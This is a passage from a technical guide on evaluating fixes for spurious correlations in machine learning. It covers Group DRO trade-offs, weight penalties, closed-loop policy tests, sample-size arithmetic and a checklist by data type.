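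This trade-off can be avoided on this task. Dong and Qin took the network trained in the standard way and ran it separately on each block of the graph. A block is a part that stays connected when any one node is removed. This eliminated the violations and left the response to two-edge attachments at 98.1%. This method works because a bridge graft leaves the original blocks unchanged, so it does not help with tasks that lack such a structure.

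All the graphs were synthetic. The two answer-changing edits also differed in more than whether they attached something; for example, the two-edge attachments used unusually light connecting edges. The study therefore shows that the choice of test can reverse the conclusion, but it doesn't show which difference between the edits was responsible.

Dong and Qin recommend testing with edits that take the same form as the training edits but change the correct answer. If training teaches a text classifier to ignore added sentences, the test should include added sentences that reverse the text's meaning. For a reward model corrected for sycophancy, the equivalent test is whether it still favours agreement when the user is right.

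### Average accuracy and lost signal

Jiang and colleagues write that methods such as Group DRO improve accuracy on the worst group but often lower average accuracy or make results more variable. On UrbanCars, Group DRO with both labels lowered average accuracy from 97.6% to 91.6%. Subsampling lowered it to 71.1%, probably because cutting each of the eight groups to 10 images leaves only about 80 of the 8,000 images.

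As on ImageNet-9, a smaller gap is not always an improvement. Group DRO with both labels reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 10.9 points, but accuracy on unusual backgrounds also fell, from 82.3% to 80.7%. Users should therefore report the accuracy in each group as well as the gap.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the data the model will meet:

expected accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share in use × accuracy in that group)

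The averages in the table imply that, when both cues match the car, standard training is right 99.2% of the time and Group DRO with both labels is right 92.4% of the time. Suppose that in deployment each cue independently matches the car with probability q. Standard training then has higher expected accuracy if q is above about 72%, and Group DRO does if q is below that. A user may still prefer Group DRO at a higher q if errors on the rare groups are especially serious.

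A correction can also remove useful information along with the cue. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines penalties on the weights of a model's last layer. These penalties shrink the weights on all features except those that experts know to be relevant, so they affect useful features that nobody has identified as well as spurious ones.

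Suppose the label is the sum of two useful features, u₁ + u₂, and a spurious feature s equals the same sum in the training data. An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, is 2 if the model uses u₁ and u₂ but 1 if it uses s, so it favours the spurious feature. Among solutions that fit the training data, an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is smallest when s has a weight of 2/3 and the useful features have 1/3 each, so the model still relies heavily on s. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, both penalties failed when the spurious feature correlated with unidentified useful features. A penalty based on each feature's causal effect worked, but they had supplied it with nearly correct effects.

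On a version of MultiNLI in which negation accompanied contradiction in training and entailment in the test, penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on negation but also harmed predictions. On coloured digits, a wide range of strengths worked. On hospital records, where the task was to predict the length of a stay in intensive care, the artificial spurious features were hard to suppress because they correlated so strongly with the outcome.

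A small weight on the spurious feature does not by itself show that the correction worked. A better check is to try several penalty strengths and measure accuracy for each on data where the correlation no longer holds. If accuracy falls along with reliance on the spurious feature, the penalty is probably removing useful signal too.

### Running the policy

None of these scores can replace a closed-loop test of a policy, in which the policy's actions determine what it observes next. Prediction error on recordings can rank policies in the wrong order, as it did for the driving policies given past positions and for the corrected hopper robot.

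The test must also break the suspected correlation. The CoinRun agent would keep passing closed-loop tests if the coin stayed in its usual place. The designer should therefore move the coin, target object or camera, changing one thing at a time, and run the original and corrected policies from the same starting positions.

Such tests also need enough attempts. If two policies each make n independent attempts and succeed with a probability of about p,

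standard error of the difference = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

When two success rates are near 50% and each is measured over 30 attempts, the standard error of their difference is about 13 percentage points, so a 10-point improvement could easily be chance. With 400 attempts each, the standard error is 3.5 points. The robot's improvement from 10.0% to 53.3% over 30 attempts is clear, but many corrections have much smaller effects.

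Reward models need a similar test, because a policy trained on a learned reward can reach situations that the comparison data never covered. The test is to train a policy or language model on the corrected reward and judge its behaviour independently of that reward.

### Checklist

| Check | Images | Text | Graphs | Acting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune without labels that users won't have | Yes, including for the baseline | Yes, including for the baseline | Yes; also keep test scaffolds and sizes out of tuning | Choose by reward or success in practice runs, not by prediction error alone |
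| Follow the rare groups throughout training | After every pass | After every pass | After every pass | Run saved versions of the policy |
| Test for other cues | Swap backgrounds, objects, textures and watermarks separately and together | Vary negation, word overlap and length; use a hypothesis-only test to look for more clues | Vary the base, scaffold and size separately | Move objects and cameras, and change instructions |
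| Make edits that should change the answer | Replace the object and keep the background | Reverse the meaning with the kind of edit used in training | Attach or alter parts that change the label; molecules need a measured label | Change the goal or add a hazard |
| Compare average and worst-group results | Yes | Yes | Yes, by scaffold, size or assay | Compare average reward with reward in the hardest setting |
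| Run a closed-loop test | Only if the model controls actions | For reward models, train a language model on the reward | Only if the model controls actions | Always, with the correlation broken |
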